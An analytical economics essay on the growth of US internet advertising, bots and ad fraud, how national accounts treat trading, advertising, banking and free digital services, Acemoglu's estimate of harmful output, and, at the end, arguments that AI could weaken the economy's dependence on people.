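US internet advertising revenue grew from $7.3 billion in 2003 to $59.6 billion in 2015 and $294.6 billion in 2025, according to the *Internet Advertising Revenue Report* (2026). The Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), the industry's trade association, commissions these figures from the accounting firm PwC. PwC surveys companies that sell advertising and makes conservative estimates for those that don't take part, but it does not audit the answers.

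Much of this money has little to do with engagement. Search advertising earned $114.2 billion in 2025, but someone searching for a plumber wants to leave the page once she finds one. Social media advertising is more closely tied to engagement. Its revenue doubled from $57.7 billion in 2021 to $117.7 billion in 2025, though the definition doesn't make clear whether YouTube is included. Adding the categories up would also count some money twice, because a video advertisement on Instagram is both "social" and "video".

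The companies' own accounts show similar growth worldwide. YouTube's advertising revenue rose from about $15 billion in 2019 to about $40 billion in 2025, when Meta's reached about $196 billion. According to the district court's ruling, Meta's advertising revenue grew from $80 million in 2009 to $161 billion in 2024. The 2009 figure is probably about ten times too low, since Facebook's 2012 share prospectus reported $764 million for that year. Measured from the prospectus figure, revenue still grew more than two-hundredfold by 2024.

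A company's growth can overstate its industry's growth, because the company may also be gaining market share. Alphabet, Meta and Amazon, the three largest sellers of advertising outside China, take 57.6 percent of total advertising revenue, up from 43.8 percent five years earlier, according to Axios' *Ad market reaches its highest share of GDP* (2026). If the whole market had grown by half in those years, their combined revenue would have nearly doubled.

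### Whether the internet replaced newspapers and television

Analysts long treated US advertising as a roughly fixed share of the economy, so that a new medium could grow only by taking sales from older ones. Silk and Berndt (2020), in *Aggregate Advertising Expenditure in the U.S. Economy*, compared several measures of total spending. Corporate tax returns include some spending on other kinds of promotion and leave out unincorporated businesses. The advertising agency McCann-Erickson typically used list prices, though large buyers get discounts. Magna Global, another agency, counts what media companies receive.

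Advertising peaked in 2000 at 2.4 percent of GDP according to the tax returns and 2.3 percent according to McCann-Erickson, and both measures later fell below 2 percent. Magna's series also declined relative to GDP, up to 2018. Digital media's share of Magna's total rose from nothing before 1996 to almost 48 percent in 2018. Newspapers' share fell from 37 percent in 1980 to 4 percent in 2018, and magazines and printed directories also lost most of theirs. Television had 28 percent in both 1996 and 2018, so digital media had taken its share mostly from print.

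The replacement may not have been dollar for dollar. Todd Juenger of Bernstein Research had expected advertising to recover its share of GDP after the financial crisis. When it didn't, he suggested the internet had helped marketers eliminate waste, according to MediaPost's *US advertising as percentage of GDP slows*. A shop that used to pay to reach a whole city can now pay to reach only the people likely to visit it. If he was right, advertisers could have spent less without losing sales.

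Since 2018 advertising has grown faster than the economy. WPP Media's *This Year Next Year 2026 Midyear Forecast* (2026) puts worldwide advertising revenue at $1.3 trillion in 2026 and says this will be the highest share of GDP since WPP Media's records began in 1999. MediaPost's *Wieser* reports analyst Brian Wieser's estimate that US advertising grew by around 10 percent a year in six of the seven quarters to mid-2025, while GDP grew by 4 to 6 percent before adjusting for inflation.

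A rough calculation shows the same change. If the $107.5 billion that IAB and PwC recorded for 2018 was 48 percent of US advertising, the total was about $224 billion, or 1.1 percent of GDP. Wieser puts digital media's share at around 70 percent in 2025, which implies a total of about $421 billion, or 1.4 percent of GDP. The two shares come from different firms with different definitions, so the size of the increase is uncertain. These figures also don't establish that US advertising has exceeded its 2000 peak, because the tax returns and McCann-Erickson's series covered more kinds of spending than Magna's.

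Some of the recent growth may be money that companies used to spend on things the media series didn't count as advertising. Online shops and other sellers of "commerce media" earned $63.4 billion from US advertising in 2025. A shampoo maker that pays to appear first in an online shop's search results may once have paid a supermarket for a shelf at eye level.

US television advertising revenue is now falling too, by 13.4 percent in 2025, though 2024 had an Olympics and a presidential election. Advertising buyers in IAB's *2026 Outlook Study* (2026) expected traditional television to keep declining in 2026, but more slowly because of that year's big events.

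### Whether time on social media has peaked

In October 2025 John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times argued that social media use had peaked in 2022, citing surveys by the research company GWI of about 250,000 adults in more than 50 countries. Respondents reported an average of 2 hours and 20 minutes a day at the end of 2024, almost 10 percent less than in 2022. Use fell most among teenagers and people in their twenties, but it was still rising in North America.

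Time spent on social media varies widely by country and also by age. In GWI's figures for 2023, people in Brazil reported more than three and a half hours a day and people in Japan less than one. A 2023 Gallup survey found that American 13-year-olds spent 4.1 hours a day and 17-year-olds 5.8. Gallup's figures are much higher than GWI's partly because Gallup asked about seven platforms separately, including YouTube, and added up the answers.

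Surveys of media use depend on people's memory and on how they interpret the question. Someone who opens Instagram thirty times for two minutes each has used it for an hour, but may remember it as two hours or twenty minutes. In 2021, Douglas Parry and colleagues pooled earlier studies and found a correlation of only 0.38 between self-reported and device-logged media use. Logs are imperfect too, because a phone's log misses what its owner watches on a television and counts videos that play while she is out of the room.

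Survey errors matter less for a trend if they stay the same from year to year, but what people count as "social media" may be changing. People who watch strangers' videos on TikTok or YouTube may think of them as television, and so report less social media use without spending less time on those apps.

Some device measurements support this doubt. Nielsen, which meters American households' television sets, found that YouTube's share of viewing rose from 8.5 percent in May 2023 to 12.5 percent in May 2025. In Britain, the regulator Ofcom, using a panel of people whose devices record their activity, reported that adults spent 4 hours and 30 minutes a day online in 2025, ten minutes more than a year earlier. That total includes work, shopping and messages, so it could rise even if social media use fell.

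A levelling-off outside North America is plausible, but the evidence for a real decline is weaker. According to exchange4media's *Global ad revenue to grow 8.9% by end of 2026* (2026), WPP Media, an agency that plans and buys advertising for clients, predicts that social media's advertising growth will slow from 2027, partly because users' engagement is levelling off.

### Less time with friends' posts

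The change in what people watch is clearer than the change in how long they watch. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that in January 2025, content from friends accounted for 17 percent of the time Americans spent on Facebook and 7 percent of the time they spent on Instagram. In two years, friends' share had fallen by almost a quarter on Facebook, which implies it had been about 22 percent, and by more than a third on Instagram. Over the same period, the share of time spent on Reels, short videos from accounts the user doesn't follow, more than doubled on Facebook and more than tripled on Instagram. On TikTok, people spent more than 70 percent of their time on the "For You" feed, which an algorithm assembles.

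Meta supplied the figures for its own apps and had a reason to want friends' share to look small. The Federal Trade Commission accused it of monopolising a market for keeping up with friends and family, and the less people used the apps for that, the weaker the case became. Still, the figures come from internal records, and the judge accepted them after a six-week trial. The figures also depend on definitions. By one count, friends' original posts made up less than 15 percent of Facebook's main feed. Another count gave 25 percent, possibly because it included posts that friends had shared from elsewhere.

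The other 83 percent of time on Facebook includes posts from pages that people follow, so it isn't the share that a recommender chose. Facebook's software also ranks friends' posts, so a recommender influences even the 17 percent. Meta has published a narrower measure, the share of Facebook's feed made up of AI recommendations from accounts people didn't follow. It put this share at about 15 percent in 2022 and about 30 percent in early 2024.

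Users' habits caused part of this shift. The court found that people post less in public and send more to friends in private messages, so feeds have fewer friends' posts to show. Many users also have friend lists full of people they no longer know well. Faster mobile networks made video practical, and TikTok's success pushed Meta to copy it. The fall in friends' share therefore doesn't show that Meta forced strangers' videos on people who wanted something else.

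Mark Zuckerberg told Meta's investors that better recommendations increased time spent on Facebook by 5 percent and on Instagram by 6 percent in the second quarter of 2025, and time on Facebook by another 5 percent in the third. Nobody outside the company has checked these numbers. If they come from comparisons with users who kept the older recommendations, they measure only how much more people used the apps than they otherwise would have, and total time could stay flat even if every claim is true.

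### Bots, fake accounts and advertising fraud

Some internet activity involves no person. The security company Imperva estimated that automated programs, or bots, produced 51 percent of web traffic in 2024, and that malicious bots alone produced 37 percent. IAB and PwC repeat a rounded version of the estimate but attribute the traffic to "AI-driven bots", although Imperva counted all bots, including those that search engines use to index pages.

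Imperva's figure counts requests to the websites it protects, so it is a poor measure of audiences. If 60 people visit a shop's website and a competitor's program checks its prices 5,000 times, bots make up almost 99 percent of the traffic without being a meaningful audience for advertising. Cloudflare, which also handles traffic for many websites, put bots' share at about 31 percent in 2024. Both companies sell protection against bots, so a high figure helps their business. The share also hasn't risen steadily. Incapsula, which Imperva later absorbed, already reported more than 60 percent in 2013.

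Social media companies have the opposite interest, because advertisers pay to reach real people. At the end of 2020 Facebook estimated that about 5 percent of its monthly active accounts were false and about 11 percent were duplicates. Its staff reviewed a sample of accounts and judged which were genuine, so the estimate would have missed any accounts that fooled them. The number of fake accounts removed is a poor substitute for such an estimate, since Facebook blocks many of them before anyone has seen them.

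Advertising fraud turns fake activity into money. Suppose a fraudster sets up a website and has a program load its pages a million times. If advertisers pay $2 per thousand views, he earns $2,000 although nobody saw the advertisements. Estimates of the total differ enormously:

- Juniper Research put losses at $84 billion worldwide in 2023, or 22 percent of online advertising spending. It used a forecasting model and published the figure with a company that sells protection against fraudulent clicks.
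- The Association of National Advertisers and the security company White Ops put losses at $5.8 billion in 2019. They monitored advertisers' campaigns for signs of bots and extrapolated from those campaigns to the market.
- The Trustworthy Accountability Group, an industry body that certifies advertising companies, has reported rates of around 1 percent in channels where it had certified the companies involved. A low rate helps it sell certification, and its studies leave out the channels where fraud is probably worst.

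None of these methods can count fraud that the detectors miss. In 2025 the research firm Adalytics reported that brands had paid to show advertisements to bots despite using well-known verification services. The true rate of fraud across the whole market is probably well above 1 percent, but there is little evidence for 22 percent.

Reuters reported in November 2025 that internal Meta documents had projected about $16 billion of revenue in 2024, or 10 percent of the total, from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Meta called the estimate rough and too broad. The scams are human-antagonistic, but filtering out bots would not remove this revenue because real people see and click on the advertisements.

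Machine-generated content has grown quickly, but supply is a poor guide to how much people consume. In November 2025 the music service Deezer said it received more than 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, about a third of all new music uploaded. These tracks accounted for only about 0.5 percent of listening, and Deezer judged up to 70 percent of those plays to be fraudulent. The video-editing company Kapwing opened a new YouTube account that year and judged that 21 percent of the first 500 short videos it was shown were AI-generated. A new account has no viewing history on which to base recommendations, so the result may not hold for regular users.

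### From 174 percent to 85 percent

US internet advertising revenue grew by 174 percent between 2018 and 2025. The table removes inflation, money that older media lost, and fraud from this growth. Older media earned about $116.4 billion in 2018 and about $126.3 billion in 2025. The 2025 figure was worth $98.6 billion in 2018 prices, a loss of $17.8 billion. The fraud rates are assumptions, since nobody knows the true rates.

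| Step | 2018, $ billion | 2025, $ billion | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | 107.5 | 294.6 | 174% |
| Undo a 28 percent rise in consumer prices | 107.5 | 230.2 | 114% |
| Subtract what older media lost | 107.5 | 212.4 | 98% |
| Remove fraud, at 5 percent in 2018 and 10 percent in 2025 | 102.1 | 189.3 | 85% |

Fraud has a large effect on growth only if its share of spending changed. If that share was 10 percent in both years, growth would be 96 percent. If it rose from 5 percent to Juniper's 22 percent, growth would be 58 percent.

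Subtracting older media's losses is the right way to measure whether advertising takes up more of the economy, but it understates how much money depends on engagement. When a car maker moves $1 million from a newspaper to Instagram, total advertising stays the same, but a business that ranks posts by engagement gains $1 million.

The inflation adjustment is also only approximate. Adjusting by consumer prices measures what advertisers gave up to buy advertising, but not how much advertising they got. Measuring that would require a price index for advertising itself, and Silk and Berndt found no public price data for roughly the first fifteen years of internet advertising. Advertising prices can move quite differently from other prices. By McCann-Erickson's indices, they rose almost 70 percent more than general prices between the early 1980s and 2006.

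### AI companions and other new products

AI companions, chatbots that play the part of a friend or partner, still earn far less than social media. The app-data company Appfigures estimated that people worldwide spent $82 million on companion apps in the first half of 2025, not counting general chatbots that people use for company. In the same six months, social media earned $52.9 billion from advertising in the United States alone.

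Estimates of AI companion use depend heavily on how it is defined. In a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, 72 percent of American teenagers said they had tried an AI companion. A Pew survey later that year found that 64 percent used chatbots but only 9 percent used Character.AI, one of the best-known companion services. Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, some of them at OpenAI, classified a sample of ChatGPT conversations and found that 1.9 percent of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection and 0.4 percent were games and role play. The 1.9 percent amounts to nearly 50 million messages a day, out of a total of about 2.5 billion.

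Apps that sell short dramas, with episodes of a minute or two that end on cliffhangers, earn much more than companion apps. Sensor Tower, another app-data company, estimated that these apps took in nearly $700 million in the first quarter of 2025, almost four times as much as a year earlier. The figure covers what viewers paid through app stores and doesn't show how many of them were glad they paid.

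Advertising could bring chatbots closer to the business model of social media. WPP Media forecasts that revenue from advertising in AI-generated search answers will grow from $5.1 billion in 2026 to more than $100 billion in 2030, more than doubling each year on average.

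## How much of this activity counts as economic growth

Spending on American internet advertising nearly tripled between 2018 and 2025, but this did not raise GDP by nearly as much, because most advertising is a cost of selling other products. When trading firms buy equipment to trade faster than each other, those purchases do raise GDP. Statisticians don't check whether anyone is better off in either case. They follow the System of National Accounts (SNA), an international standard that the United Nations revised in 2025, which counts production at market prices and generally requires only that both parties agreed to the exchange. Heroin sales therefore count, even when the buyer is desperate to stop using it, but theft doesn't, because the victim never agreed. When Britain's statistics office began to include illegal drugs and prostitution in 2014, it estimated that they had been worth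 about £10 billion in 2009.

### What a trading firm adds to GDP

The market maker in the earlier example bought 1,000 shares from one customer at $100.00 and sold them to another at $100.02. Under the SNA, it sold a service to both. Statisticians value that service by the difference between each price and the midpoint of the buying and selling prices at the moment of the trade, which gives $10 from each customer. Using the midpoint separates the charge for the service from any profit on later price changes, which is called a holding gain. GDP excludes holding gains because they don't come from producing anything.

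When Firm A sniped the stale offer at $100.02, the midpoint on that exchange was $100.01. The market maker therefore sold Firm A $10 worth of service, which Firm A subtracts as a business cost. The midpoint then moved to $100.06, so Firm A made a holding gain of $50 at the market maker's expense. Overall, Firm A gained $40 and the market maker lost $40, but their combined value added was zero. The accounting result here matches Hirshleifer's example, in which the informed farmer gained only what his neighbours lost.

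The cost of the race still enters GDP through the spread. In the example with five firms, sniping added $750 an hour to what investors paid in spreads, and all $750 counts as output of trading services. A good price index would count a wider spread as a higher price for the same trade, which would keep the increase out of real GDP (GDP adjusted for inflation).

Now suppose a trading firm takes in $100 million in a year.

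| Item | $ million | How statisticians treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Margins on customers' trades | 60 | Output |
| Gains from price changes, including snipes | 40 | Holding gains, outside GDP |
| Fees to exchanges for data and connections | 20 | An input, which they subtract from output |
| Value added (60 − 20) | 40 | The firm's contribution to GDP, from which it pays wages |
| New microwave equipment | 15 | Investment, which adds to GDP as the output of the equipment's makers |

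If the exchanges buy nothing from other firms, their $20 million is value added too. The total for trading services is then $60 million. If domestic firms made the equipment, the total rises to $75 million.

Whether that $60 million adds to GDP also depends on who the customers are. A household that trades for itself is a final buyer, so its payment counts. A pension fund's payment also counts if statisticians measure the fund's output by its costs and treat its members as the consumers, as they usually do. But when a car maker pays a spread to protect itself against currency movements, the payment lowers the car maker's value added, so GDP doesn't rise unless the price of cars does.

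Firms rarely publish the split between margins and holding gains, so Jane Street's $39.6 billion of net trading revenue in 2025 can't be treated as output. Its gain on a stake in Anthropic was not production.

The 2025 revision will make such firms look larger. According to Singh (2025), data becomes a new category of produced asset, and a firm that produces data and uses it for more than a year should record the production as investment. If the trading firm's staff spend $5 million worth of time recording and cleaning price histories, its value added rises from $40 million to $45 million, even though their work hasn't changed. The revision also gives more prominence to net domestic product, which is GDP minus the wear and obsolescence of equipment. If firms expect a rival's faster link to make $15 million of equipment worthless within three years, GDP includes the whole purchase, while net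 domestic product subtracts about $5 million in each of those years. Most countries plan to adopt the new standard around 2029 or 2030, so current figures don't include these changes.

### What an advertisement-funded video adds

Suppose shoppers spend $50 million on a brand of toothpaste. The toothpaste maker pays a video platform $10 million for advertisements, and the platform pays $4 million of that to the people who make the videos. In this example, nobody buys anything else.

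| $ million | Output | Inputs bought | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toothpaste maker | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Video platform | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Video makers | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | | | 50 |

Total value added equals what shoppers spent on toothpaste. The viewers don't appear in the table, because they paid nothing. If the toothpaste maker doubles its advertising and still sells $50 million of toothpaste, the platform's revenue doubles but GDP stays the same, because the toothpaste maker's value added falls by $10 million. Advertising growth therefore raises GDP only if it leads people to spend more on final products or if foreign companies buy the advertisements. Much of the growth in platforms' revenue has redistributed value added without increasing the total.

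The UN Statistics Division's *Treatment of "free" Digital Products in the "core" National Accounts* traces the question of how to treat free entertainment to the spread of television in the 1950s. Some economists argue that free services are missing from GDP. Others reply that GDP already includes them indirectly, through the price of advertised products like toothpaste, and that free services only make it harder to separate changes in price from changes in quantity. The experts who prepared the 2025 revision left the central rules on free products unchanged. According to a companion note from the UN Statistics Division, they proposed that countries estimate the value of these products in a satellite account, a supplementary set of figures that doesn't change GDP.

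However, the new rule on data will change the platform's accounts. If it spends $2 million on recording what people watch, GDP in the example rises to $52 million. The investment counts as $2 million whether the platform uses those records to find a viewer the right plumbing lesson or to keep her awake until 3 a.m. In an early estimate, Canada's statistics office found that the country invested between C$9 billion and C$14 billion in data in 2018, roughly half a percent of GDP. Mitchell (2023) lists other early estimates and suggests that countries use them as a starting point for their own.

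### Banks, interest and risk

Banks charge for many services through interest rates instead of fees. Suppose a bank takes $100 million in deposits at 1 percent, lends it all at 5 percent, and could borrow or lend in the money market at 3 percent. Statisticians use the 3 percent as a reference rate. The depositors accept 2 points less than the market rate in return for services such as payments, and the borrowers pay 2 points more in return for services such as assessing their applications. The bank's output is therefore

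(5% − 3%) × $100 million + (3% − 1%) × $100 million = $4 million

Now suppose the bank switches to riskier borrowers and charges them 8 percent. Its output under the same formula rises to $7 million, though it processes no more loans or payments. If $2 million of the extra $3 million covers expected defaults, the other $1 million compensates the bank for the risk of larger losses. Andrew Haldane, Simon Brennan and Vasileios Madouros of the Bank of England criticised this method in 2010. They pointed out that official figures showed the value added of British finance growing at its fastest pace on record in the last quarter of 2008, during the worst banking crisis in decades.

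Nobody counts the interest a private investor earns on a risky bond as production, even though he takes on risk for the borrower just as a bank does. In 2011 Susanto Basu, Robert Inklaar and Christina Wang proposed comparing each loan with a traded security of similar risk. If equally risky bonds pay 6 percent, the service to the riskier borrowers is worth 2 percent, the same as before. This counts the bank's work in judging applications but not its reward for bearing risk. They estimated that the official method overstated American banks' output by 21 percent and American GDP by 0.3 percent on average between 1997 and 2007. Since 2013 the United States has subtracted expected losses from defaults, but not the rest of the payment for risk, which in the example would leave output at $5 million.

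### Why finance did not get cheaper

Better statistics on banks still would not show whether the finance industry as a whole gives good value. Philippon's 2015 paper measured the price of finance over about 130 years by dividing the industry's value added by the quantity of assets it intermediates, including household and company debt, shares, and liquid assets such as deposits. If savers lend $10 trillion at 5 percent and borrowers pay 7 percent, intermediaries earn $200 billion a year, a unit cost of 2 percent.

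The finance industry's share of American GDP was high in the 1920s, low in the 1960s and high again after 1980. Philippon found that the quantity of assets explained most of these swings, so the unit cost of moving money from savers to borrowers stayed between 1.5 and 2 percent, even after computers replaced paper ledgers. He adjusted for the fact that some of the later lending, to poor households and young companies, required more checking per dollar.

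Philippon's conclusions became milder as the work went on. In the 2011 draft, he wrote that finance was less efficient than it had been a century earlier. In the 2012 version, he reported that its unit cost had risen over the previous 30 years, and in the published article he concluded that the cost was roughly constant. He later updated the series with revised data and the years after the financial crisis. In that update, *Finance productivity and distribution*, published by Brookings, he still held that the users of finance had not received the gains from better information technology.

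This is consistent with the large fall in the cost of trading shares, because share trading is only one part of finance and people trade more when trading is cheap. If the cost per trade falls by 80 percent and investors trade five times as often, they spend as much as before. The unit cost doesn't measure whether the additional trades did them any good.

Guillaume Bazot (2019), in *Financial intermediation cost, rents, and productivity*, calculated the unit cost of finance in 20 countries from 1970 to 2015. He found that most of these costs fell in the long run and moved closer together, which challenges the view that finance has not become cheaper anywhere. Most of the fall came from cheaper inputs. Unit costs were highest in the 1970s and 1980s, when interest rates were high, so researchers whose data begin or end in those decades can mistake the effect of interest rates for a change in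 efficiency.

Bazot's earlier work on Europe was less favourable to finance. *Policy Brief n°10* from the IPP, a French policy institute, reports that European finance grew from 2.3 percent of GDP in 1951 to 8.2 percent in 2007. Interest rates and other economic conditions can explain the rise in the unit cost of finance between 1970 and 1990, but the rise after 1990 coincided with banks' growing involvement in financial markets. That timing is consistent with the complaint about trading of doubtful value, but does not prove it.

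Unit cost is also an imperfect measure of efficiency. If share prices double, a fund manager who charges 1 percent a year earns twice as much for the same work, and the unit cost does not change. Efficiency could therefore have fallen while unit costs stayed constant. It could also have risen, since a saver can now move money from her phone in seconds and the measure doesn't include that convenience. Philippon's result is good evidence that American finance did not pass on the savings one might expect from computers, but it doesn't show how much of the industry is human-detached.

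### The missing value of free services

When a family stops buying a $1,000 encyclopaedia because it can use Wikipedia, GDP falls by $1,000 even if the children learn more. In a 2019 working paper, Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis, Erwin Diewert and colleagues proposed a supplementary measure, GDP-B, to include such benefits. They treat the arrival of a free service as a price cut, from a price so high that nobody would buy it down to zero. On this approach, each Facebook user gained roughly the amount she would now want for giving it up.

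As a rough calculation, if 200 million Americans each value Facebook at $500 a year, their total benefit is $100 billion a year. Spread over the 13 years after Facebook's launch in 2004, that is about $7.7 billion of new benefit each year, which would add about 0.05 percentage points to annual growth in a $15 trillion economy. With a more careful method, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that counting this benefit would have added between 0.05 and 0.11 percentage points a year to American growth, which is a lot for one free product.

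GDP-B corrects an omission, but its totals are hard to compare with ordinary GDP. Statisticians count a loaf of bread at its $3 price, although a hungry person would pay far more. Counting bread at its price but Facebook at the amount users would accept to give it up exaggerates Facebook's importance relative to bread. The survey answers also add up to implausible totals. The median amounts in the 2017 survey for search engines, maps and social media come to $21,500 a year, more than half of what many Americans earned.

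Services that people use because others do pose a further problem. Adding the $55 that the average TikTok user wanted for quitting while others stayed would raise GDP-B, although the campus study suggests that she would be better off if everyone quit. This problem is much smaller for maps, which users in the same study valued even when the choice was whether everyone would give them up.

A more cautious method treats the free video as barter, in which viewers trade their attention for entertainment. Statisticians would then value the videos at what advertisers pay for that attention. In the toothpaste example, this raises GDP from $50 million to $60 million. The method needs no surveys, but it gives a useful lesson and a compulsive binge the same value if they carry the same advertisements. A UN Statistics Division draft of the new SNA's chapter on digitalisation also provides for an extended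 account, separate from GDP, with an alternative treatment of free platforms.

### Acemoglu's calculation of harmful output

Most adjustments for free services make the economy look better than GDP suggests. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2025) adjusted in the other direction because he was concerned that AI would create "bad" new tasks that earn revenue but have negative social value, such as manipulating consumers more effectively.

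Acemoglu took the size of the harm from an earlier version of the campus study, whose figures differ slightly from the later ones. Users valued their own access to TikTok at $59 a month and to Instagram at $47, an average of $53. They would have paid $28 to get everyone in their social network off TikTok and $10 to get everyone off Instagram, an average of $19. Acemoglu assumed that the platforms could turn the whole $53 into revenue. On that assumption, each $53 of revenue comes with $19 of harm to users, or 36 cents per dollar.

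For the revenue, he added up the sales of Meta, Alphabet, Snapchat, TikTok and X, which came to $460 billion, or 1.64 percent of American GDP. He included $78 billion of spending on computer security, or 0.28 percent, and assumed that attackers spend at least a third as much as defenders. The sum is about 2 percent of GDP, and

2% × 0.36 = 0.72% of GDP

Someone who looked only at revenue might conclude that these activities had raised GDP by 2 percent, although people were worse off by the equivalent of 0.72 percent. (The published article misplaces the decimal point and prints 0.072 percent.)

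The 2 percent figure is too high for two reasons. First, most advertising is a cost to other businesses, as the toothpaste example shows, so platform revenue doesn't simply add to GDP. The same applies to much of what companies spend on security. Second, Acemoglu divided the worldwide sales of Meta and Alphabet by US GDP alone, though each company earned less than half of its revenue in the United States.

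The harm per dollar is even less certain, because it rests on one set of survey answers from American college students. The table shows the result with other reasonable inputs.

| Inputs | Harm per dollar of revenue | Revenue, percent of GDP | Loss, percent of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's own | $0.36 | 2.0 | 0.72 |
| Acemoglu's, counting students who don't use the platforms | $0.57 | 2.0 | 1.13 |
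| The later campus figures | $0.29 | 2.0 | 0.59 |
| The later figures for TikTok alone | $0.44 | 2.0 | 0.87 |
| The later figures for Instagram alone | $0.13 | 2.0 | 0.26 |
| Acemoglu's, without Alphabet or computer security | $0.36 | 0.55 | 0.20 |

Using the later study's medians instead of its averages would turn the loss on Instagram into a gain. The result depends just as much on which companies are counted. Alphabet accounts for two-thirds of the $460 billion, mostly through search, the free service people were least willing to give up in the choice experiments. No one has found that students would pay to abolish search engines. But the loss per dollar could be larger than Acemoglu assumed, because platforms probably earn less than $53 a month from each user. If they earned $20, the same $19 loss would be 95 cents for each dollar earned.

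Critics doubt that we can learn much about AI from the calculation. In Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Tyler Cowen objects that people use the image generator Midjourney because it is fun, not because all their friends are on it. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* adds that Acemoglu gives no evidence that harmful new tasks will outweigh useful ones. Both objections are fair, though Acemoglu describes the calculation as extremely preliminary and says that useful new tasks could make AI's effects much more positive. He also leaves the 0.72 percent out of his main forecast.

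On his assumptions, even a small loss could matter. He estimates that AI will affect 4.6 percent of the work in the economy within ten years and cut the cost of that work by 14.4 percent. Together, these imply a gain of 0.66 percent (4.6 percent of 14.4 percent) in total factor productivity, the output that an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. A loss of 0.72 percent would cancel that gain, but the loss shouldn't be subtracted from it, because the loss comes from platforms that already exist. The estimated gain is also based on experiments with AI tools from 2023 or earlier. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, note that low forecasts of AI's effect on growth consider only models such as GPT-4 and not their successors.

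Acemoglu is right that harmful products can add to measured output, as the heroin example shows. But his calculation doesn't establish how large the loss is. With other defensible inputs, the loss ranges from trivial to larger than the entire gain he forecasts.

### Locks, lawyers and other defensive work

William Nordhaus and James Tobin made a broader correction in *Is Growth Obsolete?* (1972). They argued that people buy some things only to prevent or repair something bad. A country that needs a bigger army because its neighbour built one is no better off than before, although spending on both armies counts towards GDP. Nordhaus and Tobin called such spending "regrettable" and subtracted it, along with commuting and some drawbacks of city life, then added the value of leisure and housework. They concluded that growth was real but slower than conventionally measured. By their main estimate,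 welfare per person in the United States grew by 1.1 percent a year between 1929 and 1965, while conventional net output per person grew by 1.7 percent.

Much of the gap between the two rates depends on how leisure was valued, so the gap does not measure regrettable spending. It is also hard to decide which spending is regrettable. Heating protects people from cold and food protects them from hunger, so a strict accountant could subtract almost everything. A narrower test works better for human-detached activity, counting only spending that people could safely cut if other people cut theirs too. This includes spending on armies and on locks against burglars, but not on heating.

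Turner argues that work of this kind is a growing share of rich economies. He imagines 100 farmers whose methods improve until 50 can grow all the food. People are better off if the other 50 make washing machines, but not if 25 become criminals and 25 become police. Measured productivity still rises in the second case, because statisticians value public services at what they cost. His real examples include cybercriminals and the experts who defend against them, election campaigners, compliance officers, and estate agents who help people exchange houses that already exist.

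Such work affects GDP differently depending on who pays for it. When a couple hire two divorce lawyers to fight over a house, the lawyers' fees count towards GDP because the couple are consumers. When two companies hire lawyers to fight over a patent, the fees are a business cost, and measured productivity falls because more people produce the same final output. Turner suggests that this effect helps explain why productivity has grown slowly despite better computers.

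He also points out that rents doubled from 6 to 12 percent of British GDP after 1985, as people competed for scarce housing. This illustrates how spending can rise without anyone being better housed, but it is weaker evidence about real growth, because a price index for rents should remove increases that come from competition for the same homes.

Turner's main statistic is that financial and business services employed 18 percent of American workers when he wrote, up from 13.2 percent in 1992. The category is far too broad to support his conclusion, because it includes engineers, architects and office cleaners as well as litigators and traders. It can also grow even if the work stays the same. If a car maker outsources its cleaning to a contractor, for example, those jobs move from manufacturing to business services.

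Labour surveys could help test the argument by asking lawyers, marketers and security staff every few years how much of their time they spend opposing someone else's efforts. A patent lawyer might help an inventor license a pump one day and fight a rival over who owns it the next, and only the second kind of work belongs in Turner's total. Existing tables of which industries buy from each other would then show how much of this work is a business cost and how much consumers pay for directly.

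Researchers could also study what happens when all the companies in an industry cut back at once. The United States banned cigarette advertisements from television and radio in 1971. Tobacco companies spent much less on advertising afterwards, but total cigarette sales did not fall, which suggests that much of the earlier spending had only moved smokers between brands. However, broadcasters also stopped carrying most of the anti-smoking messages that had run alongside the advertisements, which may also have kept sales up. Turner's account of how economies might change is plausible, but it will lack a measured trend to support it until there are more such studies and better surveys.

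### Growth, output and welfare

In the table, output is "real" if the figure in the accounts corresponds to something that someone receives.

| Activity | Is it growing? | Is its measured output real? | Does it raise welfare? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market making | Trading volume has grown, but firms' revenue includes much else | Mostly, because investors get the trades they pay for | Yes, if market makers compete |
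| Latency arbitrage | Unknown, because firms don't report it separately | The profits stay outside GDP, but wider spreads and equipment count | No, on present evidence |
| Finance as a whole | Its share of American GDP has been high since 1980 | Partly, because bank output can include payment for bearing risk | Much of it does, but its unit cost in the United States has not clearly fallen |
| Advertising on ranked feeds | Revenue has grown fast, while time spent may have levelled off | Mostly, apart from fraud, but it is largely a cost of other products | It varies by product and user, and TikTok probably lowered it on the campuses studied |
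| Free search and maps | Search advertising has grown | The advertising is real, but users' benefit is outside GDP | Yes, by a large and uncertain amount |
| Defensive and zero-sum work | Plausible, but nobody has measured it well | The work is real, and it adds to GDP when a final buyer pays | It protects whoever pays, but everyone would gain from needing less of it |

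## Whether AI could loosen the economy's dependence on people

When Edelman and colleagues call people's importance to companies and countries a brake on human-detached and human-antagonistic activity, they are summarising an argument that AI safety researchers have developed over about ten years. It has four steps:

1. Companies need people as workers and customers, and states need them as taxpayers and soldiers.
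2. This need forces companies and states to serve people at least moderately well.
3. AI could meet the need instead.
4. Activity that ignores or harms people would then face less resistance.

The third step gets most of the attention because it is a forecast about technology. There is more historical evidence on the second step, and the fourth is less obvious than it first appears.

### Companies that sell only to each other

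In the Slate Star Codex post *Ascended Economy?* (2016), Scott Alexander imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers want to support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and its batteries end up in a car that takes a child to football practice. The company then replaces the inventor, the workers and the chief executive with software and robots, because each replacement raises profits. An automated fund buys the shares. The batteries now go into trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies. If every company did the same, the economy could keep building mines and factories even though nobody wanted what they made.

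Alexander's smallest example is a steel company that buys only mining robots and a robot company that buys only steel. Suppose a robot mines 10 tons of steel before it wears out, and making a new one takes 8 tons. A hundred robots mine 1,000 tons, which is enough to make 125 new ones. After ten rounds, the number of robots has grown to 931 without either company selling to people.

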